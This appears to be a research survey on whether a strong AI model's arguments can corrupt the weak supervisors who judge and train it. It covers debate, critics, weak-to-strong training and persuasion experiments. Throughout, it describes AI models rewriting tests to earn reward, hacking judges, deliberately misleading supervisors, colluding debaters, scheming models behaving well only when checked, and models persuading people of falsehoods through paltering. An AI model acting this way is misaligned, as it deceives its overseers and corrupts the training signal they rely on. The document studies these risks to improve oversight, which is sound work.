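# Can a strong model's arguments corrupt the weak supervisor that learns from them?

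## Weak supervisors and why they are given a stronger model's arguments

Developers train and check AI models using judgements of the models' outputs. A weak supervisor is a person or smaller model that judges the outputs of a more capable model, called the strong model. A supervisor that cannot do a task often cannot tell whether the strong model has done it well. One remedy researchers have discussed since at least 2018 is to let the strong model give the supervisor arguments for its answers.

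Suppose a small language model has to mark a larger model's answers as correct or incorrect, and the larger model will then learn from the marks. One question asks what people use to lift large masses of magnetic material, such as scrap iron or rolls of steel. The larger model has answered "electromagnets", and the small model cannot tell whether that is right. Its developers therefore give it the larger model's explanation: current through a coil wound round an iron core creates a magnetic field, which attracts the metal. This explanation is sound. But Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the same question and had a larger model argue the other side as well. It produced a false explanation, in which the field is too weak for heavy loads and electromagnets only hold metal in place or move it about. Both explanations use numbered steps and textbook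 vocabulary, so a supervisor that knows no physics has little besides the prose to judge them by.

### How judgements become training

Developers can use a supervisor's judgements of answers as labels, adjusting the strong model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until it reproduces such judgements. They can also turn judgements into rewards, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form. A person watches two short clips of a simulated agent and picks the one closer to the goal. A program works out the reward function that best explains the person's picks, and the agent practises against that function, requesting more comparisons where it is least certain. To teach the agent a backflip, the person spent less than an hour giving feedback while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice,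 so most of the agent's feedback came from a model of the person's judgement.

Some developers replace the human judge with an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind describe a set-up where an AI judge's verdict is the reward. They use an AI judge partly because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which people cannot read quickly enough.

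Training strengthens whatever the supervisor approves. A robot being trained to grasp an object learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. The equivalent problem is harder to see in language models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches models merely to "sound" truthful. A supervisor's careless mistakes should mostly average out over many labels, but a model can learn a consistent blind spot like any other pattern. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that this can lead to solutions that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed.

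Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry about a wider effect. A coding agent that earns reward by rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass learns that specific trick. If this happens often enough, it may also develop a general tendency to act as though the ends justify the means.

Supervision of this kind gets weaker as models improve. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. A person cannot demonstrate others, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, but can easily recognise when they go well. In a third group, a person cannot judge even a finished and explained answer, because the flaw is too subtle to notice without help. RLHF depends on people recognising good work, so it starts to fail on this third group.

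Supervisors can struggle to judge a model's code even when the program is short. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The model's code checks whether a file's full path begins with those characters. The check looks right but is insecure, because the path of a folder called `/safedir2` begins with the same characters. A reviewer in a hurry would probably pass it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

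### Helping the supervisor judge

One response is to improve the supervisor's judgement. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as developing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In most versions, the supervisor sees output from the strong model, or a copy of it, before deciding. Below, "judge" means a supervisor that is making a decision.

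In the debate method that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of attack and reply that the debaters think decisive, not every consideration that bears on the choice. The exchange stops when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind. The method assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

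A debate can be about a single answer. In the version that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, one model (again "Alice") proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, a second ("Bob") attacks it, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The developers use the ruling to train the models. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob is free to lie. But Bob must not collude with Alice, because debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already somewhat misaligned could agree to fool the judge.

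In consultancy, the judge questions a single strong model, the consultant, which argues for one answer without an opponent. Michael and colleagues used human judges and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary RLHF, where one person also faces one unreliable expert, though a model in normal use may well be right more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges instead of people, which is cheaper and makes the gap in ability easier to vary.

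A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and points out what is wrong with the answer. For the file-path program, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built flagged the prefix check as insecure and named a function that compares paths properly. Critics are used in the hope that the judge can confirm a fault it could not have found alone. Saunders and colleagues say that AI assistance in general relies on a key assumption, that evaluating the help is simpler than evaluating the original task. Where this assumption fails, a critic may report bugs that do not exist and lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. McAleese and colleagues add that critics may remove some human biases from the labels while introducing consistent new ones.

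### Training past the supervisor's errors

The other response leaves the supervisor as weak as it is. Developers train the strong model on the flawed labels and hope that it generalises past the flaws. Burns and colleagues argue that this could work because a strong model has already absorbed most of what it needs from its general training. A model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. However, the training objective rewards the model for imitating the labels, including their errors. Future models may be especially good at imitating these errors, since they learn from so much human text and will predict human mistakes well.

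To study the question without waiting for superhuman models, Burns and colleagues replace the human supervisor with a small model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, that is, answers known to be correct from an independent source. This is the weak supervisor. Measure its accuracy, then have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a strong model, the student, on those weak labels and measure its accuracy.
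3. Fine-tune the same strong model on true labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as with true ones, 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it did worse. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues give accuracies of 90.0% for the weak supervisor, 91.5% for the student and 93.4% for the ceiling. The student gained 1.5 points out of a possible 3.4, so PGR is 44.1%. Because this gap is so narrow, a change of a tenth of a point in the student's accuracy moves PGR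 by about three points. PGR also requires true labels, so nobody can compute it on tasks that people cannot evaluate.

Writers use the terms differently. The Alignment Forum post *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* argues that, on the usual definitions, weak-to-strong training is a model of the supervision problem for testing oversight methods, whereas most writers treat it as a method that rivals or complements them.

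### Combining the two, and the circle that results

Two posts from 2023 proposed joining the approaches. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and a co-author of the weak-to-strong work, listed ways to do this in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In one, people use AI assistance to compare a model's outputs. Developers then use weak-to-strong methods to train their most powerful model on those comparisons, so that it can serve as the reward model for other models. In another, people judge a set of debates, and the powerful model learns to extend their judgements to new debates.

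Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, went further and argued that researchers should treat the two as one research direction. In one of the post's hybrids, a human rater asks a model to criticise two of its own responses, then compares them and records a degree of confidence. Developers train only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with a term in the objective that favours confident predictions. Filtering by confidence helps if raters are more accurate when they are more confident, but a persuasive, mistaken critique could make a rater confident in the wrong judgement.

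Lang and colleagues later carried out the first such combination. They introduced the help at an earlier stage, by training the weak supervisor itself on the strong model's debates.

In all of these schemes, the strong model supplies arguments, the supervisor uses them to make judgements, and the judgements become labels or rewards that train the strong model. The trained model then supplies the next arguments, and the loop repeats. If the model is wrong about a question but argues well enough to win the supervisor's approval, training makes the wrong answer more likely and may also reinforce the style of argument that won approval. An unaided supervisor makes mistakes too, but they need not match the model's. The help in these schemes comes from the model being trained, whereas OpenAI's developers themselves drew the white lines that helped evaluators see what the robot was doing.

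Versions of this loop already exist outside the laboratory exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly use their own systems to help build the next generation, and that each generation shapes the next more as the systems do more of the work. Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, the company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement this way.

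Independent investigators depend on AI in a similar way. The evaluation organisation METR examined a 2026 hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents, which had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe the remaining doubt about whether that AI had reported truthfully on the agents.

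Learning from a strong model's arguments may make a weak supervisor more accurate, or it may lead the supervisor to adopt the model's errors and approve answers that contain them.

McAleese and colleagues argue for assisting supervisors on the grounds that models will keep improving and human intelligence will not, so refusing assistance means relying on supervisors who already miss a lot. In a 2023 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that an assistant that only helps with evaluation has an even easier job, which makes the assistant easier to check. Leike also wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that early work on critics had shown assistance was easier to achieve than expected.

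Those who distrust the strong model's help accept that it has useful knowledge, but deny that a supervisor can get at that knowledge safely in the cases that matter. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that AI help with research is dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, because flawed human judgement lets the AI's errors go undetected there. Lang and colleagues, who favour using the help, concede that a strong model may deliberately mislead the supervisor it helps to create, and so damage it. Leike's related worry about weak-to-strong training is that developers take a "leap of faith" on tasks nobody can evaluate, and that a superhuman model should be able to recognise when they are doing so. Leike proposed adding checks on whether a model's claims are consistent with one another,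 until the model isn't capable enough to lie and still pass them all.

Radhakrishnan writes that if the strong model is not scheming against its overseers, researchers can test a protocol on questions whose answers they know. If the model is scheming, it may behave well on exactly those questions and misbehave elsewhere, and Radhakrishnan leaves open how anyone could then gain much confidence in weak-to-strong methods. A commenter on the post says more bluntly that no weak-to-strong technique will look good when a red team controls the strong model, though some oversight techniques will.

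Much of the disagreement is about whether checking an argument is still easier than answering the question when the arguer is more capable than the checker. Chen and colleagues avoided the issue by using benchmarks to test whether a proposed fix had worked, which is possible only where a trustworthy benchmark already exists.

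## What it means for an argument to corrupt a supervisor, and how to measure it

An argument corrupts a supervisor on a question if it makes the supervisor's judgment on that question worse than it would have been otherwise. A single wrong verdict therefore does not establish corruption, since the supervisor might have made the same mistake without the argument.

The simplest form of corruption is a harmful switch, in which a supervisor that would have answered correctly alone answers incorrectly after reading an argument. A helpful switch is the reverse. A supervisor can also get worse without switching answers, for instance by dropping from 90% to 60% confidence in a correct answer, which matters if developers use that confidence in training.

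*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful switch. An AI agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. An AI judge queried the database, found all 200 rows and passed the work with confidence 0.99. The researchers then reran the judge with one addition to its instructions, a false statement that a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge found the same 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work. An unsupported assertion is only a minimal form of argument, but because nothing else changed, it clearly caused the switch.

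### Four cases

A strong model can pass an honest mistake to its supervisor by arguing in good faith for a wrong answer. In deliberate manipulation, the model has the right answer but argues for another. The two cases may produce identical transcripts, but they need different remedies, because making the model more accurate reduces honest mistakes but does not prevent deliberate manipulation.

Sometimes the argument only exploits a weakness the supervisor already had. Brown and colleagues' judge gave more weight to "definitely" than to "might", and more to a domain expert than to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. The judge already deferred to confident authority before it saw the false note, so removing the note would not remove that tendency. If training rewards a model for winning approval, it may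 learn to seek out such weaknesses, which is called judge hacking.

In the fourth case, the supervisor becomes less independent of the strong model while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose it errs on 20 questions in 100 both before and after it starts reading the strong model's arguments, but afterwards its errors fall on questions the strong model also gets wrong. It has lost right answers on questions where the strong model needed correcting, and gained as many on questions the strong model already got right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports something similar among AI agents that debate one another. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point for two of three models, while unanimous wrong answers became more common for all three.

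### Reading an argument and training on it

A supervisor can learn from an argument by reading it while deciding. If the supervisor is a language model with fixed weights, it retains nothing from the argument once the text is gone, but its verdict remains and may be used to train the strong model. People, by contrast, retain some of what they read. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants classify simulated medical cases with help from a biased AI. The participants kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped.

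Developers can instead train the supervisor on questions that come with both the strong model's arguments and true labels, meaning independently known answers. This training penalises the supervisor when it follows an argument to a wrong answer, so it may learn which arguments to trust. But because the labels cover only the final answer, training does not penalise the supervisor for accepting a false step in an argument for the right answer. What it learns about which arguments to trust may also fail on new questions where the strong model argues differently.

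If a supervisor is trained to reproduce a strong model's arguments or their conclusions, with no outside answer to correct it, it learns to imitate their errors too. This can leave false beliefs and bad methods in the supervisor's weights, or in its habits if the supervisor is a person, where they affect how it answers questions that come with no argument.

### Why accuracy hides the losses

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and gets 70 right alone. Arguments then cause 12 helpful and 8 harmful switches:

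| | Right after the argument | Wrong after the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, which looks like a modest success. Yet the judge has lost 8 of its 70 right answers, or 11.4%, while correcting 12 of its 30 wrong ones, or 40%. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy alone, $h$ the share of wrong answers the arguments correct and $d$ the share of right answers they destroy, the accuracy afterwards is

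$$a' = a + (1-a)h - ad$$

At these rates, the arguments help a judge that is right less than about 78% of the time and hurt one that is right more often. A judge that starts at 90% would fall to about 84%, because it has many more right answers to lose than errors to correct.

Overall accuracy can hide offsetting changes in real experiments too. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of one model discuss 200 multiple-choice questions. The discussion overturned 6 correct majorities and corrected 5 wrong ones, so the majority's accuracy only moved from 76.0% to 75.5%.

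In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief about a topic and others to hold a false one, then had a single consultant argue to them. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges given the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those given the false one. These changes partly offset each other, so overall accuracy fell only from 51.5% to 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

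Counting switches towards and away from the right answer is better than looking at accuracy alone, but the counts must be compared with how many answers were right or wrong to begin with. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that when AI judges changed their answers after a challenge, 56–63% of the changes led away from the right answer, and 70% did under the heaviest pressure. These figures don't by themselves show a bias towards error. A judge that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and switches at random would make 80% of its switches in the wrong direction, because 80% of its original answers were right. The two rates $h$ and $d$ avoid this problem.

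Measuring both harmful and helpful switches also shows how much a defence reduces the helpful ones. Brown and colleagues added an instruction telling the judge not to defer to any stated verdict. Harmful switches fell from 18% of right answers to 5%, but helpful switches also fell, from 30% of wrong answers to 12%. Li and colleagues calculated that ignoring the discussion in all their debates would have prevented 251 losses but also 804 corrections. A developer who tracked only harmful switches would have chosen to ignore the discussion and made the system worse.

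### How far an argument should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a judge ought to change its mind. For an answer A,

$$\frac{P(\text{A true} \mid \text{argument})}{P(\text{A false} \mid \text{argument})} = \frac{P(\text{A true})}{P(\text{A false})} \times \frac{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{A true})}{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{A false})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the judge is to see this argument if A is true than if A is false.

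Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of being true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An adviser tosses a coin to decide which answer to defend, and argues equally well for either. The judge is as likely to hear a good argument for A when A is false as when it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 60%. If it instead treats the argument as three times as likely when A is true as when it is false, its odds rise to 4.5 to 1, an unjustified increase in confidence to about 82%.

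This credulity also makes the judge less accurate. When the coin comes up for the other answer, B, the judge's odds for A fall to 0.5 to 1 and it picks B. The judge therefore follows the coin on questions like this one. If its original 60% was well calibrated, it goes from 60 right answers in 100 to 50, because it makes 30 harmful switches and 20 helpful ones.

The same factor of three would be correct for an adviser that defends whichever answer it believes and is right three times in four. Both advisers might produce the same text, word for word, but Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that a listener must take into account how each came to say it. In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, a clever arguer works for whichever of two box owners pays more and argues that that owner's box contains a diamond, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more.

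Yudkowsky's example of a biased coin shows how much a listener's conclusion can depend on the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, the chance that the coin favours heads is 8 in 9. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is only 1 in 17.

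A judge rarely knows the adviser's rule, so it also has to estimate the adviser's reliability. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one reports as if by coin toss. A judge that thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable should use a likelihood ratio of 3, so it would make the unwarranted move to 82% in good faith.

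In this model, the message also changes the judge's trust in the source. If the adviser supports A, which the judge already favoured, trust rises from 50% to about 55%. If the adviser supports B, trust falls to about 44%. Collins and colleagues found that people revise their trust in this direction. This is a problem for a weak supervisor, because it will trust an adviser less for being right about something surprising and more for repeating the supervisor's own mistake.

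The coin-tossing adviser can still be useful, because a judge can check the content of an argument as well as hear its conclusion. Suppose the judge finds a flaw in 70% of the arguments for false answers, and wrongly thinks it has found one in 10% of those for true answers. Arguments for true answers then pass the check 90% of the time and arguments for false answers 30% of the time, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If the argument passes, the move from 60% to 82% is justified, even though a coin chose the side. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* itself warns against using a speaker's bias as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument.

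In economics, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies when a decision maker can learn from advisers who have a stake in the decision and supply verifiable information. It finds that a shrewd decision maker who knows which facts are relevant and what each adviser wants may not need rival advisers, because they can ask why an adviser left something out. But a weak supervisor often knows little about the question, and a strong model may write false arguments whose flaws the supervisor cannot find. If the supervisor finds flaws equally often in the arguments for both sides, the likelihood ratio is back to 1.

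### Controls a study needs

The first control is an unaided baseline. Brown and colleagues ran their judge three times without the false note and took the majority verdict, so that they would not mistake ordinary variation between runs for the note's influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people advised by AI and found that 20 recorded a decision both before and after the advice. The earlier decision matters because agreement with advice is, by itself, weak evidence of reliance on it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when a person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can infer whether the person relied on it.

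A judge asked the same question twice may change its answer merely because it has thought again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) attributes a substantial share of the answer changes in AI debates to self-reflection. A careful study therefore asks some judges a second time without showing them an argument. It can also show judges an empty or invented argument. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every AI judge changed its verdict at least as often after seeing fabricated opinions from other judges as after seeing real ones, so the changes cannot be credited to the real judges' reasoning.

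Researchers should also have the strong model argue the same question both ways. Otherwise a judge that believes everything looks excellent whenever its adviser happens to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this arrangement OpenTrust and note that it would score well on accuracy although it involves no oversight at all. They propose a different measure, the agent score difference:

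$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is its probability for the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge that believes everything gives 1 in both cases and scores 0. On a question where its 60% lean is correct, the credulous judge from the Bayesian example scores 0.41 before hearing the arguments and 0.20 afterwards, so the advantage of arguing for the truth has halved.

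Where no true answer exists, researchers can still measure persuasion by varying the advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took court cases that had split the original judges and randomly assigned AI advocates to the two sides. If only the merits counted, each advocate would win half the time. Stronger advocates typically won 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that, by this measure, a judge that cannot evaluate arguments and decides at random looks perfectly resistant to persuasion.

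Studies need to report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's use of AI advice overall but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this separation still needs the no-explanation baseline. In a trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Without the no-explanation group, the students given correct explanations would still have done better than those given misleading ones, and this could have been mistaken for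 evidence that correct explanations helped.

The last control is a later test without the argument, as in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Carro and colleagues suggest a useful variation: asking about something related that the arguments never mentioned. For example, after a debate about American supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s, they ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

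### Two hard cases

Suppose an adviser tells a supervisor that electromagnets lift scrap iron because the current makes metal lighter, and this moves the supervisor from the wrong answer to the right one. On this question, the argument has caused a helpful switch and no corruption. But the supervisor may then conclude that an electromagnet would lift copper equally well, when it would have said no without the argument. The definition counts this as corruption only if researchers also apply it to later questions.

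There is evidence that this happens to people. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, found that correct AI advice with incorrect explanations led people to infer flawed reasoning strategies, and the harm appeared after they had stopped working with the AI. Something similar may explain part of the benefit that Brown and colleagues measured. Only about a third of their judge's helpful switches came from better investigation. In most of the others, the judge reached the right answer without properly justifying it, and it would presumably have followed a false note just as readily.

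The other hard case is a supervisor misled by a sincere expert. Suppose the expert is right on 90 questions in 100 and the supervisor on 70. Each question has two possible answers, their errors are independent, and nothing indicates which cases either gets wrong. The supervisor does best by always deferring to the expert, which corrects 27 of its wrong answers but replaces 7 right answers with wrong ones. On those 7, the expert has corrupted the supervisor's judgement, although neither did anything unreasonable, because the definition concerns the effect on the judgement and assigns no blame.

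To tell whether a loss was avoidable, researchers must also compare the supervisor's performance with the best it could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets that benchmark at the performance a person would reach by optimally combining their own information with the AI's. By that standard, the 7 losses were unavoidable results of a sound policy. The judge that counted 200 rows in the database could have avoided its error, since it had checked the facts directly and the only evidence against them was an unexplained verdict. Brown and colleagues classed 67–75% of the harmful switches by their two Claude judges as this kind of failure, in which the judge reaches the correct conclusion and then defers. If developers use the resulting verdicts as labels, the strong model trains on the same wrong answer whether or not the supervisor's deference was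 reasonable.

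## How people judge when a strong model argues to them

A strong model's arguments may convince people because they are good, or just because they are long, detailed and confident. Persuasion experiments offer the most direct evidence, but most measure opinions, and a changed opinion isn't necessarily an error. A quiz avoids this problem because each question has a known answer.

### A quiz with helpful and misleading partners

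In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran such a quiz with 1,242 people. Of these, 888 answered ten two-option questions, a mixture of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, who was either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner should argue for the right or the wrong option. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it for winning people over. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 instead, with partly different questions.

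| Partner | Correct when alone | Partner argues for the right answer | Partner argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude moved people further than the human persuaders did, both toward right answers and toward wrong ones. Listening to Claude would have helped quiz takers only if it argued for the right answer on more than about 55% of questions. For DeepSeek, the threshold is about 68%.

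Claude's true arguments corrected a net 41% of the answers people got wrong alone, while its false arguments overturned only 22% of the answers they got right. This gap doesn't necessarily show that truth had an advantage, because people who are right often know the answer and are harder to sway than people who are wrong, who are often guessing. If each quiz taker either knew an answer or tossed a coin, they would have to know about 40% of the answers to score 70.2%. On that crude assumption, Claude's false arguments overturned about half of the lucky guesses, and its true arguments corrected about two-fifths of the unlucky ones. People's own knowledge probably protected them more than any ability to spot a bad argument.

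Quiz takers did learn something about Claude as they went. Their compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, and did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. This is encouraging for oversight, but it depends on the person being able to tell when the model is wrong, which a weak supervisor can do on few questions.

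Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Liu and colleagues tested whether length, emotional tone or several markers of confidence could explain Claude's persuasive advantage. When they tested all of these together, only Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" still helped explain it, and they caution that these words may be a proxy for something they did not measure. DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation.

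### Many claims, not always true

A much larger experiment suggests that models persuade people more when they give more facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. The models shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, which was the largest shift for any instruction. Telling the models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Each additional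 checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

When told to use evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second model to pick whichever of at least twelve candidate replies was most likely to persuade. For the open-source models, this made conversations more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

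It is less clear whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole experiment, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. People may therefore give false claims no more weight than true ones. They may even discount some false claims, but not enough to keep a model that makes many claims, some of them false, from being the most persuasive.

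*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The number of checkable claims a persuader made accounted statistically for much of the models' advantage over expert humans, and also helped predict which humans were more persuasive. This is a correlation, and a persuader who makes more claims may also be better in other ways.

Because these were opinions, the 10.6 points don't measure how often a supervisor would approve a wrong answer. Participants in an online survey also have little reason to check what they read. But the volume of claims would still be a problem for a supervisor. Someone who receives 25 claims in nine minutes has about 20 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. Some of the effect also lasted, with participants still showing 36–42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o.

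### Persuading people of falsehoods

A model can often change people's beliefs without giving an argument. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and to revise each rating after an AI called the statement true or false. Half of them also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. For false news headlines, a verdict of "true" without an explanation raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a verdict of "false" without an explanation lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, around 70% of the total shift came from the verdict.

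Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. That comparison is hard to interpret, because someone who already believes a true headline can't come to believe it much more when an honest AI confirms it. The effect of faulty logic is better evidence that an explanation's quality matters. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the stated reasons did not support the conclusion, though the researchers found no such effect for true headlines. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it.

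The study also shows that ground-truth labels can be wrong. One printed example treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This trivia item does not affect the results above, which concern the headlines.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Like a weak supervisor, these participants began without a firm answer. An automated fact-check rated 91% of their theories as false, so participants who moved towards believing their theory were usually becoming less accurate.

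In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their belief in the theory they discussed averaged 55 out of 100 beforehand. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The gap between these two changes was small enough to be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against them), though across all four experiments combined they rated the model more favourably when it argued against a theory. The advantage for truth was clearer among large changes of mind, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points away from a theory and 7% moving that far towards one. The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, because earlier studies with this method had found almost no change among people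 who discussed an unrelated topic.

The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. Costello and colleagues then told it to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The rise in belief was smaller partly because in some conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, which the researchers call paltering. As with the selectively reported coin flips, checking that each claim is true would not protect a supervisor.

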